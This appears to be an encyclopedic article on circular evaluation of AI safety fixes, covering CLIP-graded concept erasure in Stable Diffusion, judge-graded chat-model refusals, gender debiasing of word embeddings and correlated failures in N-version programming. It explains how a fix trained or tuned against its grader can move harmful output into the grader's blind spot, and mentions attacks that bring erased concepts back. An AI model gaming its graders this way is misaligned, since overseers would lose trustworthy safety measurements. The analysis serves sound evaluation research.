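# Circular evaluation of AI safety fixes: when the fix and its grader share the same representations

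## Safety fixes, graders and the parts they share

Generative AI models sometimes produce output that their developers do not want, such as pornographic pictures, instructions for making weapons or imitations of a living artist's style. A safety fix is any change meant to make a model produce less of this output. To test a fix, researchers run the changed model on a list of prompts and pass the results to a grader, which is any model or program that scores outputs for safety. Scoring outputs by eye is slow when there are many of them. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, generated ten images for each of 4,703 prompts to test one fix, or about 47,000 images for a single version of the model.

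The evaluation of a safety fix becomes circular when the grader depends on the same parts as the fix, such as the same weights or training data. Both may then miss the same kind of harmful output. When that happens, the fix leaves the output in place, the grader passes it, and the published score overstates how much harmful output the fix removed. The problem arises in somewhat different ways for image generators and chat models.

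### An image generator scored by CLIP

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an openly available image generator and, according to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), the one used most in studies of concept erasure. Concept erasure means altering or steering a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the generator into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A network called a U-Net starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, taking in the prompt's vectors each time through its cross-attention layers. A decoder then converts the resulting compressed code into pixels.

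Stable Diffusion v1-4 uses the text encoder from another model, CLIP ViT-L/14, without changing its weights. The Hugging Face model card, *stable diffusion v1 4*, describes it as a "fixed, pretrained text encoder".

That other model, CLIP, places images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 pairs, so there are N × N ways to match an image to a text, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders together to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N real pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog"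 therefore end up close together. Blind spots could arise where captions on the web rarely distinguish two sorts of picture, because training then does little to separate their vectors.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this closeness into a grade for image captions. They took the cosine between the image's vector and the caption's, set any negative value to zero and multiplied by 2.5, because the cosines they observed ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Work on image generators more often multiplies by 100:

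CLIP score = max(100 × cos(image, text), 0)

Lightning AI's *CLIP Score* documents a software package that computes this version of the metric. The package's default model is CLIP ViT-L/14, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses that model's text encoder.

As a toy example with two-number vectors, suppose the text "a photo of Snoopy" has the vector (1, 0) and the generated image has the vector (0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28, and the score is 28. If the same prompt produces an image with a vector of about (0.20, 0.98) after erasure, the score drops to 20.

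*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports CLIP scores of 28.51 for Snoopy, 26.57 for Mickey and 27.43 for Spongebob before any erasure, and treats a lower score as stronger erasure. But in one of Lightning AI's worked examples, even an image of random pixels scores about 24 against "a photo of a cat". That example uses a smaller CLIP model, and scores from different CLIP models are not directly comparable, according to *CLIP Score*, part of the documentation for the erasure-testing toolkit eval-learn. The 24 therefore can't be used as a baseline for the Snoopy score, but it suggests that only a few points may separate a recognisable character from random noise.

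CLIP can also classify an image by finding which of several texts is nearest to it. To test whether an object has been erased, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) generates 200 images from the prompt "a photo of the {erased class}" and classifies them with CLIP, counting lower accuracy as better erasure. The practice goes back at least to *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), which combined the CLIP score for a phrase such as "Grumpy Cat" with a two-way classification between the erased concept and its replacement.

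In tests like these, CLIP's text encoder processes the erased concept's name twice, once to guide the U-Net and once to produce the vector that CLIP scores the picture against.

Researchers also compute CLIP scores on ordinary prompts to check that the generator still draws what users ask for, and there a high score is good. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-L/14 only for this check, while *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses CLIP scores both for this check and to measure erasure. eval-learn cautions that a model that still generates nudity can score well on ordinary prompts, so a good score there is not evidence of erasure.

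### How erasure methods pick out a concept

Kim and Qi sort erasure methods into three groups. One group, fine-tuning methods, retrains some of the model's weights. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains how one of these methods, ESD, works. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions points towards the concept. To steer the new model away from the concept, ESD multiplies that difference by a strength setting, subtracts it from the no-prompt prediction, and trains the new model to output the result whenever the concept's name appears in the prompt.

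Closed-form methods compute new weights in a single calculation, without a training loop. They find a matrix W that minimises ‖W·c_erase − W₀·c_target‖², where W₀ is the original matrix in a cross-attention layer, c_erase is the text vector for the concept to erase, such as "Van Gogh", and c_target is the vector for something harmless, such as "artist". The edit makes the U-Net respond to "Van Gogh" as it used to respond to "artist". Extra terms keep the edit from disturbing other concepts.

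The remaining methods leave the model's weights unchanged and act while the image is being generated. Safe Latent Diffusion, the fix that Schramowski and colleagues tested, uses a list of unwanted things alongside the user's prompt, beginning "hate, harassment, violence, suffering". At each step the model makes three noise predictions, one with no text, one with the prompt and one with the list, and the method uses them to push the image towards the prompt and away from the list. It needs no outside classifier because it relies on the associations the generator has already learned for those words.

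In ESD, the closed-form edits and Safe Latent Diffusion, a researcher names the concept in words, CLIP's encoder converts the words into vectors, and the fix acts on whatever the generator associates with those vectors. The generator can still produce harmful images from other vectors.

### A chat model scored by a related judge

To fix a chat model that answers dangerous requests, its developer collects such requests, pairs them with refusals or with ratings of the model's answers, and trains the model until it declines. People can supply the ratings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research by Ulurmak and Kurban, describes approaches such as Constitutional AI, in which a language model instead supplies critiques or preferences based on principles that people wrote. The developer then tests the trained model on new requests. A grader called a judge, which is a language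 model prompted or trained to assess text, receives each request and answer with a written rule and labels the answer.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, as judged by the grader. If the grader labels 170 of 200 answers as refusals, the rate is 85 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, which an attacker has written or optimised to get round the fix, that yield output the grader labels harmful. If it labels 24 of 200 answers harmful, the rate is 12 per cent. The two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, even on the same prompts, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an attacker nothing useful.

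Both figures are hard to interpret without the rules used to produce them. Ulurmak and Kurban note that protocols differ in how many attempts they allow and in how they treat partial compliance or an empty disclaimer. A 12 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes about 72 per cent over ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. A judge that treats an opening apology as a refusal will pass an answer that apologises and then gives the instructions.

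Image research has its own versions of these measures. Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which a classifier still finds the erased concept, so lower is better despite the name. When the prompts are adversarial, this measure is called an attack success rate. Every version relies on a grader to determine what counts, so the grader's mistakes affect the result.

In the chat case, unlike the image case, the model and its judge may share no weights. If they come from the same developer, though, they probably share much of their training text, and perhaps the instructions that raters followed and a style of refusing.

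### Degrees of grader overlap

Grader overlap is what the fix and the grader have in common, and it comes in degrees. It is greatest when the two share identical weights, as when CLIP ViT-L/14 scores images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even then the overlap is partial, because the generator contains CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder, and the U-Net and decoder contain no CLIP weights. The image encoder is still related to the generator, because CLIP's training aligned its outputs with those of the text encoder. Some papers grade with a closely related model instead. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), for example, scores images with a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images.

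A grader can also put a new classifier on top of an existing encoder, as Q16, a common grader for inappropriate images, does. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built Q16 in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) to help people document image collections, and named it after a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for datasets. They froze both CLIP encoders and learned two new vectors, one for inappropriate images and one for the rest, from about 1,500 photographs that volunteers had rated for moral content. A new image gets the label of the nearer vector. In cross-validation the best version reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 78 to 85 per cent for conventional networks trained on the ImageNet collection. The published code now defaults to CLIP ViT-L/14.

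Q16 needs only two vectors to classify images because CLIP already separated most offensive images from harmless ones. But Q16 relies on CLIP's image encoder to tell images apart, so it always classifies two images with the same CLIP vector the same way. Grading a fix with Q16 instead of CLIP score therefore removes less of the overlap between the fix and its grader than it seems to.

Unlike Q16, which it usually accompanies, NudeNet does not use CLIP. notAI-tech's *NudeNet* describes a detector built on YOLOv8, a family of object-detection networks. The detector draws boxes around body parts and faces and gives each one of 18 labels, such as exposed or covered belly. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), for example, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 15 after the fix, on the same 4,703 prompts and counting only detections with a confidence of at least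 0.6. Its scope is narrow, however, because it has no label for violence or hateful symbols.

Distillation produces a less visible kind of overlap. Suppose a research group asks a large judge to label thousands of chat answers and trains a small judge to reproduce the labels. The small judge may have a different architecture and a different maker, but it learned which answers to label harmful from the large one. If a developer trains a chat model with the large judge and then reports scores from the small one, the fix and the grader share a source of labels. Image graders can also be trained on labels derived from another model. NudeNet's developers trained an earlier version of the detector on 160,000 automatically labeled images, with labels derived partly from a classifier's heat maps.

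Ulurmak and Kurban see a conflict of interest when a chat model, or another model from its family, evaluates safety-filtered versions of that chat model, since language models may favour text that resembles their own. This bias can arise even if the developer did not use the judge in training.

The loosest connection between a fix and its grader is shared training data. CLIP ViT-B/32, the model that Hessel and colleagues used, shares no weights with ViT-L/14, but both learned from the same 400 million image-caption pairs, and gaps in those captions could affect both. Another example, less directly about safety, involves picture quality. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) rates images after style erasure with an aesthetic score from LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training images. Stable Diffusion's developers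 had fine-tuned the generator on a LAION subset chosen for high predicted aesthetic scores.

### Circularity and ordinary grader error

An evaluation is circular if the grader gets the same cases wrong as the fix does. This is separate from overlap, which describes how the two systems were made. All graders make mistakes, and many of those mistakes don't make the fix look better.

In the Safe Latent Diffusion tests, an image counted as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The share of flagged images fell from 39 per cent with plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 9 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting. Schramowski and colleagues considered Q16 overcautious and estimated its false alarm rate at roughly 9 per cent, so they assumed that most of the remaining flags were wrong. False alarms make a fix look worse than it is, but correcting for them does not reveal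 harmful images that neither Q16 nor NudeNet flagged.

A grader can also miss harm without making the evaluation circular. If it misses one harmful image in ten at random, both before and after the fix, it undercounts both times but still gets the percentage reduction right. It overstates the reduction when it misses a larger share of the harmful images that remain after the fix.

Painted nudes might form such a cluster. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the weakest setting of their method may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in artistic ones such as oil paintings. If a grader flags painted nudes as reliably as photographed ones, its count after the fix is sound whatever encoder it uses, but if it misses them, the count is too low. Even a detector like NudeNet, which shares no weights with the generator, could miss them if its training images were mostly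 photographs. Overlap between a fix and its grader is therefore a reason to suspect that they make the same mistakes, and shared weights are presumably a stronger reason than shared data. Confirming the suspicion requires examining the harmful outputs that remain after the fix and how the grader scored them.

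## Why shared errors make a fix look better than it is

How much a shared blind spot inflates a result depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Suppose a model produces H harmful outputs and its grader has sensitivity s. Leaving aside harmless outputs that the grader flags by mistake, the measured harm M is

M = s × H

Let H₀ and s₀ be the values before the fix, and H₁ and s₁ the values after it. The share of measured harm that survives the fix is

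M₁ / M₀ = (s₁ / s₀) × (H₁ / H₀)

The second factor is the share of true harm that survives. If the grader is less sensitive after the fix than before, the first factor is below 1 and the measured fall in harm is larger than the true fall.

For example, suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 400 of them harmful, and the grader catches 360. After the fix the grader catches 18, so measured harm has fallen by 95 per cent. Someone who checked every output by hand might find that the original 400 had met these fates:

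| What happened to the harmful outputs | Number | Flagged after the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Became harmless | 242 | No |
| Stayed harmful in a form the grader recognises | 18 | Yes |
| Stayed harmful but changed into a form the grader misses | 100 | No |
| Stayed harmful, and the grader had always missed them | 40 | No |

In this case the number of harmful outputs actually falls from 400 to 158, or by 60.5 per cent. The grader detects only 18 of the remaining 158, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90 per cent to about 11 per cent.

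Readers could not detect that drop from the counts of 360 and 18 alone, or from the grader's accuracy on a benchmark that predates the fix. To estimate s₁, people have to label outputs from the fixed model, including some that the grader passed. They can then use those labels to correct the rate.

### Passive overlap and optimisation against the grader

The measured fall in this example is 34.5 percentage points too high, for two reasons. The first is passive overlap, in which the fix leaves unchanged what the grader misses, as with the 40 outputs that the grader always missed. If the fix had made the other 100 outputs harmless, 58 harmful outputs would remain and the true fall would be 85.5 per cent, so passive overlap accounts for 9.5 points of the error. The remaining 25 points come from those 100 outputs, which the fix changed into harmful outputs that the grader misses.

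Passive overlap can exaggerate a fix's effect only by a limited amount. If the fix leaves alone everything the grader missed at the start, the true fall is s₀ times the measured fall, where s₀ is the grader's sensitivity before the fix. A grader that starts with 90 per cent sensitivity can then exaggerate the fall by at most ten percentage points, since a measured fall of 100 per cent would be a true fall of 90 per cent. Validating the grader on outputs from the unfixed model helps here because it gives an estimate of s₀.

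Moving harm into the blind spot has no such limit. A fix that changed all 360 detectable outputs into forms the grader misses would score 100 per cent without removing any harm. This can happen when developers train a model to lower the grader's harm score, because training rewards any change that lowers it, whether or not the output becomes less harmful.

A team can also optimise against the grader without training on its scores, for example by trying twenty settings of a fix and publishing the one with the lowest attack success rate. Some settings will score well because they leave little harm, and others because the grader misses the harm they leave. Choosing the lowest rate favours both. A held-out judge doesn't protect against this if the team used it to choose the setting.

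### A bias score that reaches zero by construction

In the extreme case, from research on gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the fix removed exactly the quantity that the grader measured. A word embedding gives each word a vector, learned from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses have vectors that are close together.

Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), used word vectors of 300 numbers each, learned from Google News. They took the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" and for nine other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", and called the main direction the ten differences shared the gender direction, g. They defined direct bias as the average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over the vectors w of words that should be gender-neutral, where c sets how strict the measure is. For 327 occupation words, with c = 1, the average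 was 0.08.

Their fix subtracts from each neutral word's vector its component along g and rescales the result to length 1. Every neutral word is then at right angles to g, so its cosine with g is zero, and so is the direct bias. This would be true of any embedding, whatever stereotypes its other directions contained. A second step makes each neutral word equally distant from the two words of a gendered pair, and the paper proves that this makes a related measure, pair bias, zero too.

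The subtraction changes little else. Suppose two words have a cosine similarity of 0.60, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with g. The gender direction contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the similarity between the words. After the fix, that similarity is (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.56. Both words now have a bias score of zero, but they are almost as similar as before.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether stereotypes survived in these similarities between words. They examined the vectors from the 2016 fix, called hard-debiased vectors, and a second set, GN-GloVe, trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users could drop. In one test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most gender-biased words into two clusters without seeing any labels. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender association of 4,000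 others. They also checked whether words that had leaned male or female before the fix still had neighbours that leaned the same way.

| Test | Hard-debiased vectors (before the fix) | GN-GloVe (ordinary GloVe) |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 92.5% (99.9%) | 85.6% (100%) |
| Classifier accuracy | 88.88% (98.25%) | 96.53% (98.65%) |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours' | 0.686 (0.741) | 0.736 (0.773) |
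| The same correlation for professions | 0.606 (0.747) | 0.792 (0.820) |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it could still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction was "only an indicator and not the complete manifestation of this bias".

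Their tests have limits. They used the most strongly biased words, for which gender is easiest to recover, and took the labels from the gender direction in the untreated vectors. The results show that the old grouping of words survived, but not how much harm it would do in a hiring tool or a search engine.

For the 2016 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate analogies generated from the vectors, such as "he is to doctor as she is to nurse". A majority of the ten raters called 19 per cent of the top 150 analogies stereotyped before the fix and 6 per cent after it. The raters did not use the embedding to judge stereotypes, so this is better evidence than the zero on the geometric measure. However, the method picked the analogies by how closely they followed the she–he direction, which the fix had altered, so stereotypes that lay in other directions were less likely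 to reach the raters. Bolukbasi and colleagues described one such "indirect" bias, in which "receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and acknowledged that they had no ground truth for measuring how much of this bias the fix removed.

### What later erasure research added

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, searched for directions to remove instead of picking one by hand. They trained a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to predict gender from the vectors, then removed the direction it relied on. They repeated this on what was left, for 35 rounds in total. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent. A measure of how well clusters matched gender fell from 100 per cent to 0.31 per cent, and the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance.

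The new method did well on the 2019 clustering and classification tests. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and the correlation between professions' original bias and the bias of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. *Null It Out* defines protection relative to a stated class of classifiers, and it claimed protection only against linear ones.

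An experiment two years later shows optimisation against a grader more directly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used classifiers built on kernels, similarity functions that allow curved boundaries. After linear erasure, such a classifier still identified gender with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then trained an eraser against a classifier with one kernel. The eraser hid gender from classifiers with that kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it. A paper that tested the eraser only with the kernel used in training would have reported success.

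Later methods are designed to prevent more kinds of classifier from recovering the erased attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that a suitable classifier could partly recover attributes even after erasure methods had retrained the language model. Their method minimises a broader measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute.

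In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) proved that erasure is complete and loses nothing else if two conditions hold. The erased vector must be statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier can recover the attribute from it, and the original vector must be perfectly recoverable from the erased vector plus the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and training on finite data may not fully meet the two conditions.

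Even when a released vector is completely independent of a secret, someone with extra information may be able to recover the secret from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example with two fair coin flips, Z and W, where Z is the secret. Suppose the released vector is a single bit that equals 1 when the flips differ. The bit alone gives no information about Z, so a grader without W would correctly find nothing, but a user who knows W could work out Z exactly.

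How much the leftover information matters depends on what the vectors will be used for. In a test on short biographies, *Null It Out* used a linear classifier to predict people's professions from vectors produced by the language model BERT. After erasure, a summary measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. Designing the erasure method to target linear classifiers was reasonable because the application used one. Generated images and chat answers, however, are usually viewed or read by a person, and CLIP or a related judge is only a stand-in for that person.

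Geometric scores have not reliably predicted bias in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared the two across hundreds of trained models that detected hate speech or worked out which person a pronoun referred to, and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the two kinds of metric had often measured different biases. After matching the words the metrics used, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others.

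### Separately written programs that fail together

Choosing a grader from a different developer removes some of the overlap, but two systems can make the same mistakes without sharing any parts. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s through N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

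Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, collected 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

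Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when numbers are rounded. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

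Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not show that N-version programming fails. Supporters of the technique still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically how such coincidences arise. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that might be written for a task that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs they fail together with probability

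mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs fail together would be only the first term. Two programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures and each of the remaining 1 per cent causes half of all programs to fail. A single program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25 per cent, a hundred times higher.

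Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges adds to a single judge. In an illustrative calculation by Eckhardt and Lee, a majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000.

A similar formula applies to a fix and its grader. For each harmful output of the original model, let r be the chance that the fix leaves it in place and m the chance that the grader misses it. If the fix does not change m, then

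measured share remaining = true share remaining − Cov(r, m) / (1 − mean of m)

The covariance, Cov(r, m), is positive when the fix tends to leave the same outputs the grader tends to miss. In the passive part of the earlier example, the fix leaves all 40 of the outputs the grader always misses and 18 of the other 360. The true share remaining is 14.5 per cent, and subtracting the covariance term of 9.5 per cent gives the measured share of 5 per cent.

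Shared weights or training data can make the covariance positive, but so can difficulty alone. A dim, cluttered painting might be hard for a fix to suppress and for any detector to recognise. If the fix works best on the outputs that the grader misses, the covariance can be negative, and then the measured fall is too small.

Language models also make overlapping mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that adjusts for agreement by chance:

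k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, k is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues used a refined version of k that also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Replacing an old judge with a better one from another developer may therefore reduce the error rate without making the remaining errors more independent.

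### When a related grader is still informative

Shared errors barely distort a comparison between fixes if they affect each fix equally. Suppose one fix leaves 100 harmful outputs, another leaves 200, and the grader catches half of each. It reports 50 and 100, so both counts are too low, but the ranking and the ratio are correct.

A grader can rank the worse of two fixes higher if that fix moves more harm into the grader's blind spot. In the 1,000-output example, the fix has a measured fall in harmful outputs of 95 per cent but a true fall of only 60.5 per cent. A second fix might remove 300 of the 400 harmful outputs and leave the grader's sensitivity at 90 per cent. The grader would then catch 90 of the 100 that remain, so the measured and true falls would both be 75 per cent. The second fix is better, but it scores lower. Comparisons are most at risk of this error when one method uses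 the grader, or a closely related one, and the competing methods do not.

A related grader is also informative when a fix fails its test. The number of harmful outputs it correctly flags is the minimum number that remain. If the grader correctly flagged 300 outputs after the fix, the true number would have fallen from 400 by at most 25 per cent, however many others the grader missed. If it correctly flagged only 18, we would know that at least 18 remained, but we would have no useful upper limit.

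A bad result is also easier to check by hand than a good one. Some flags may be false alarms, and Schramowski and colleagues believed that most of the flags remaining after Safe Latent Diffusion were. But if the grader flags 18 of 1,000 outputs, a person can look through those 18 in a few minutes. Checking a good result means searching the other 982 for harm that the grader missed.

Suppose a fix is equally likely to remove harm or merely to change its form. Two graders each pass 90 per cent of the fixes that work, but the unrelated grader passes 20 per cent of those that don't, while the related grader passes 80 per cent. With these invented rates, a pass from the unrelated grader raises the chance that the fix works from 50 to 82 per cent, while a pass from the related grader raises it only to 53 per cent. A fail lowers it to 11 per cent with the unrelated grader and to 33 per cent with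 the related one. The related grader is less informative either way, but its fails are much more informative than its passes.

Knight and Leveson relied on the same asymmetry. They identified failures by comparing the 27 programs with a 28th, which they trusted after several million earlier tests. They would have missed a fault common to all 28, but as they pointed out, such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion that separately written programs fail together. If they had reported that the programs failed independently, the same undetected fault would have been a reason to doubt that result.

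## What published safety evaluations use as graders

Researchers who test concept erasure often grade the results with CLIP. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) lists the measures that 20 erasure studies used. Seventeen of the studies used at least one measure based on CLIP, and two, DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit, used no other kind.

Some of the 17 used CLIP only to check that the generator still drew other things properly. A second tally in the paper separates that purpose from grading erasure:

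| Measure | Purpose | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between the text and the erased model's image | Erasure | 8 |
| CLIP accuracy at telling the erased concept from an alternative | Erasure | 2 |
| Error rate of another two-way CLIP classification | Erasure | 1 |
| Accuracy of a pre-trained classifier | Erasure | 7 |
| Share of images in which a classifier does not find the erased object | Erasure | 3 |
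| Attack success rate | Erasure under attack | 2 |
| CLIP score on captions from a standard image collection | Other concepts | 6 |
| CLIP score compared with the original model's output | Other concepts | 5 |

A study can appear in more than one row, so the first three rows show that between 8 and 11 of the 20 studies graded erasure with CLIP. The tally does not record which CLIP model each study used, and it covers only the papers Fuchi and Takagi chose to review.

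Kim and Qi describe the field's practice differently. In their survey, researchers commonly measure erasure with a pre-trained classifier and reserve CLIP score for checking that images still match ordinary prompts. The two accounts are partly compatible, because CLIP can be the pre-trained classifier. The measures' names also conflict, because three of the 20 studies use nearly the same name as Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" for the opposite share, where higher is better.

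These surveys show how exposed the field is to circular evaluation, but not how much circularity has inflated its results. A count of papers that used CLIP doesn't measure how many supposedly erased concepts CLIP failed to detect. Measuring that requires scoring the same images with other graders.

### Erasure papers from 2026

Researchers were still using CLIP to grade erasure in 2026. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns, churches and tench (a freshwater fish) from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the same CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder as version 1.4. They then used CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify whether each object was still in the picture. They also used it to compute CLIP scores on ordinary prompts. They used NudeNet for nudity and a classifier from earlier research for Van Gogh's style, so the overlap was greatest for objects.

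After erasing "gun", the paper's method had an attack success rate of 0.00 on ordinary gun prompts, compared with 0.02 for ESD and 0.08 for UCE, a closed-form method. Two automated attacks, which search for prompts that bring the concept back, raised the rate to 0.02 and 0.04 for the paper's method and to 0.20 and 0.47 for ESD. The paper names no other grader for objects, so CLIP was presumably also used to grade these attacks. A gun that CLIP did not recognise would then have counted as erased in all three tests.

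In their test, the language model GPT-5.0 also wrote both the varied descriptions of each concept that the method learned to suppress and the prompts for testing the result. This overlap did not involve the grader, but it would make the test easier than one with prompts from ordinary users if GPT-5.0 tends to describe churches, for example, in a limited number of ways.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, the 2026 paper that scored Snoopy and other cartoon characters, used CLIP score as its only numerical measure of erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, without naming the CLIP model. It says this follows the protocol of earlier work, and it copies its competitors' scores from a previous paper. The metric persists partly because new methods can be compared with published scores only if they are measured the same way, and rerunning every older method under a better metric takes time and computing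 power.

The same paper shows how much a result can depend on which metric is used to measure erasure and which to measure preservation. To check that erasing Snoopy had not damaged other characters, the researchers used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On FID, the new method preserved Spongebob better than its closest competitor, AdaVD, with 7.42 against 8.56. But in the supplementary results, Spongebob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74 with the new method and only to 27.25 with AdaVD. The researchers treated the new method's lower score as secondary, though they would have read a fall of that size as partial success for a character they meant to erase.

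Video researchers have used CLIP to check other graders. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested whether erased concepts could be brought back in three text-to-video models. They first graded the videos with specialised detectors: an image classifier for objects, NudeNet for nudity and a face-recognition model for celebrities. Because such detectors may be biased by their training data, they added CLIP similarity as a "detector-independent assessment", followed by human judgements on a subset of the videos.

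"Independent" here means independent of the specialised detectors. The term is reasonable for these video models, which encode prompts with T5-family text encoders rather than CLIP. It would be misleading for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP may be the grader most closely related to the generator. Xie and colleagues also used a rise in CLIP similarity as evidence that a concept had returned, and a clear rise is informative even when the grader is related to the generator.

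### The argument over CLIP score

In 2024 researchers were already disagreeing about whether CLIP should grade erasure. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) defended using CLIP because it can compare an image with any phrase, whereas a generator can draw too many concepts for anyone to build a classifier that detects them all. They called CLIP's alignment score "the most suitable existing metric" for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

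Bui and colleagues also noted a weakness in CLIP, writing that its training set does not include sexual and other "not safe for work" content, which makes it less reliable at detecting such content. OpenAI has not released that training set, and Q16's accuracy suggests that CLIP can still detect some of this content. But if Bui and colleagues are right, CLIP is weakest on the kind of image that safety fixes most often target.

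Bui and colleagues used ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, to grade the erasure of objects such as cassette players and garbage trucks, with 500 generated images per class. For lack of an alternative, they used CLIP scores to measure side effects on other concepts, with 200 images for each. The paper calls the scoring model "clip-vit-base-patch14", which mixes the names of two OpenAI models. Only one of them contains Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so a reader can't tell how closely the scorer was related to the generator.

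Fuchi and Takagi (2024) made the case against CLIP score in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, a year before their survey of metrics. They erased "Eiffel Tower" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four methods and used CLIP to score how closely the new images matched the tower's name. On a 0-to-1 scale, the original model scored 0.256, ESD 0.111, SPM 0.190, their own method 0.212 and UCE 0.213.

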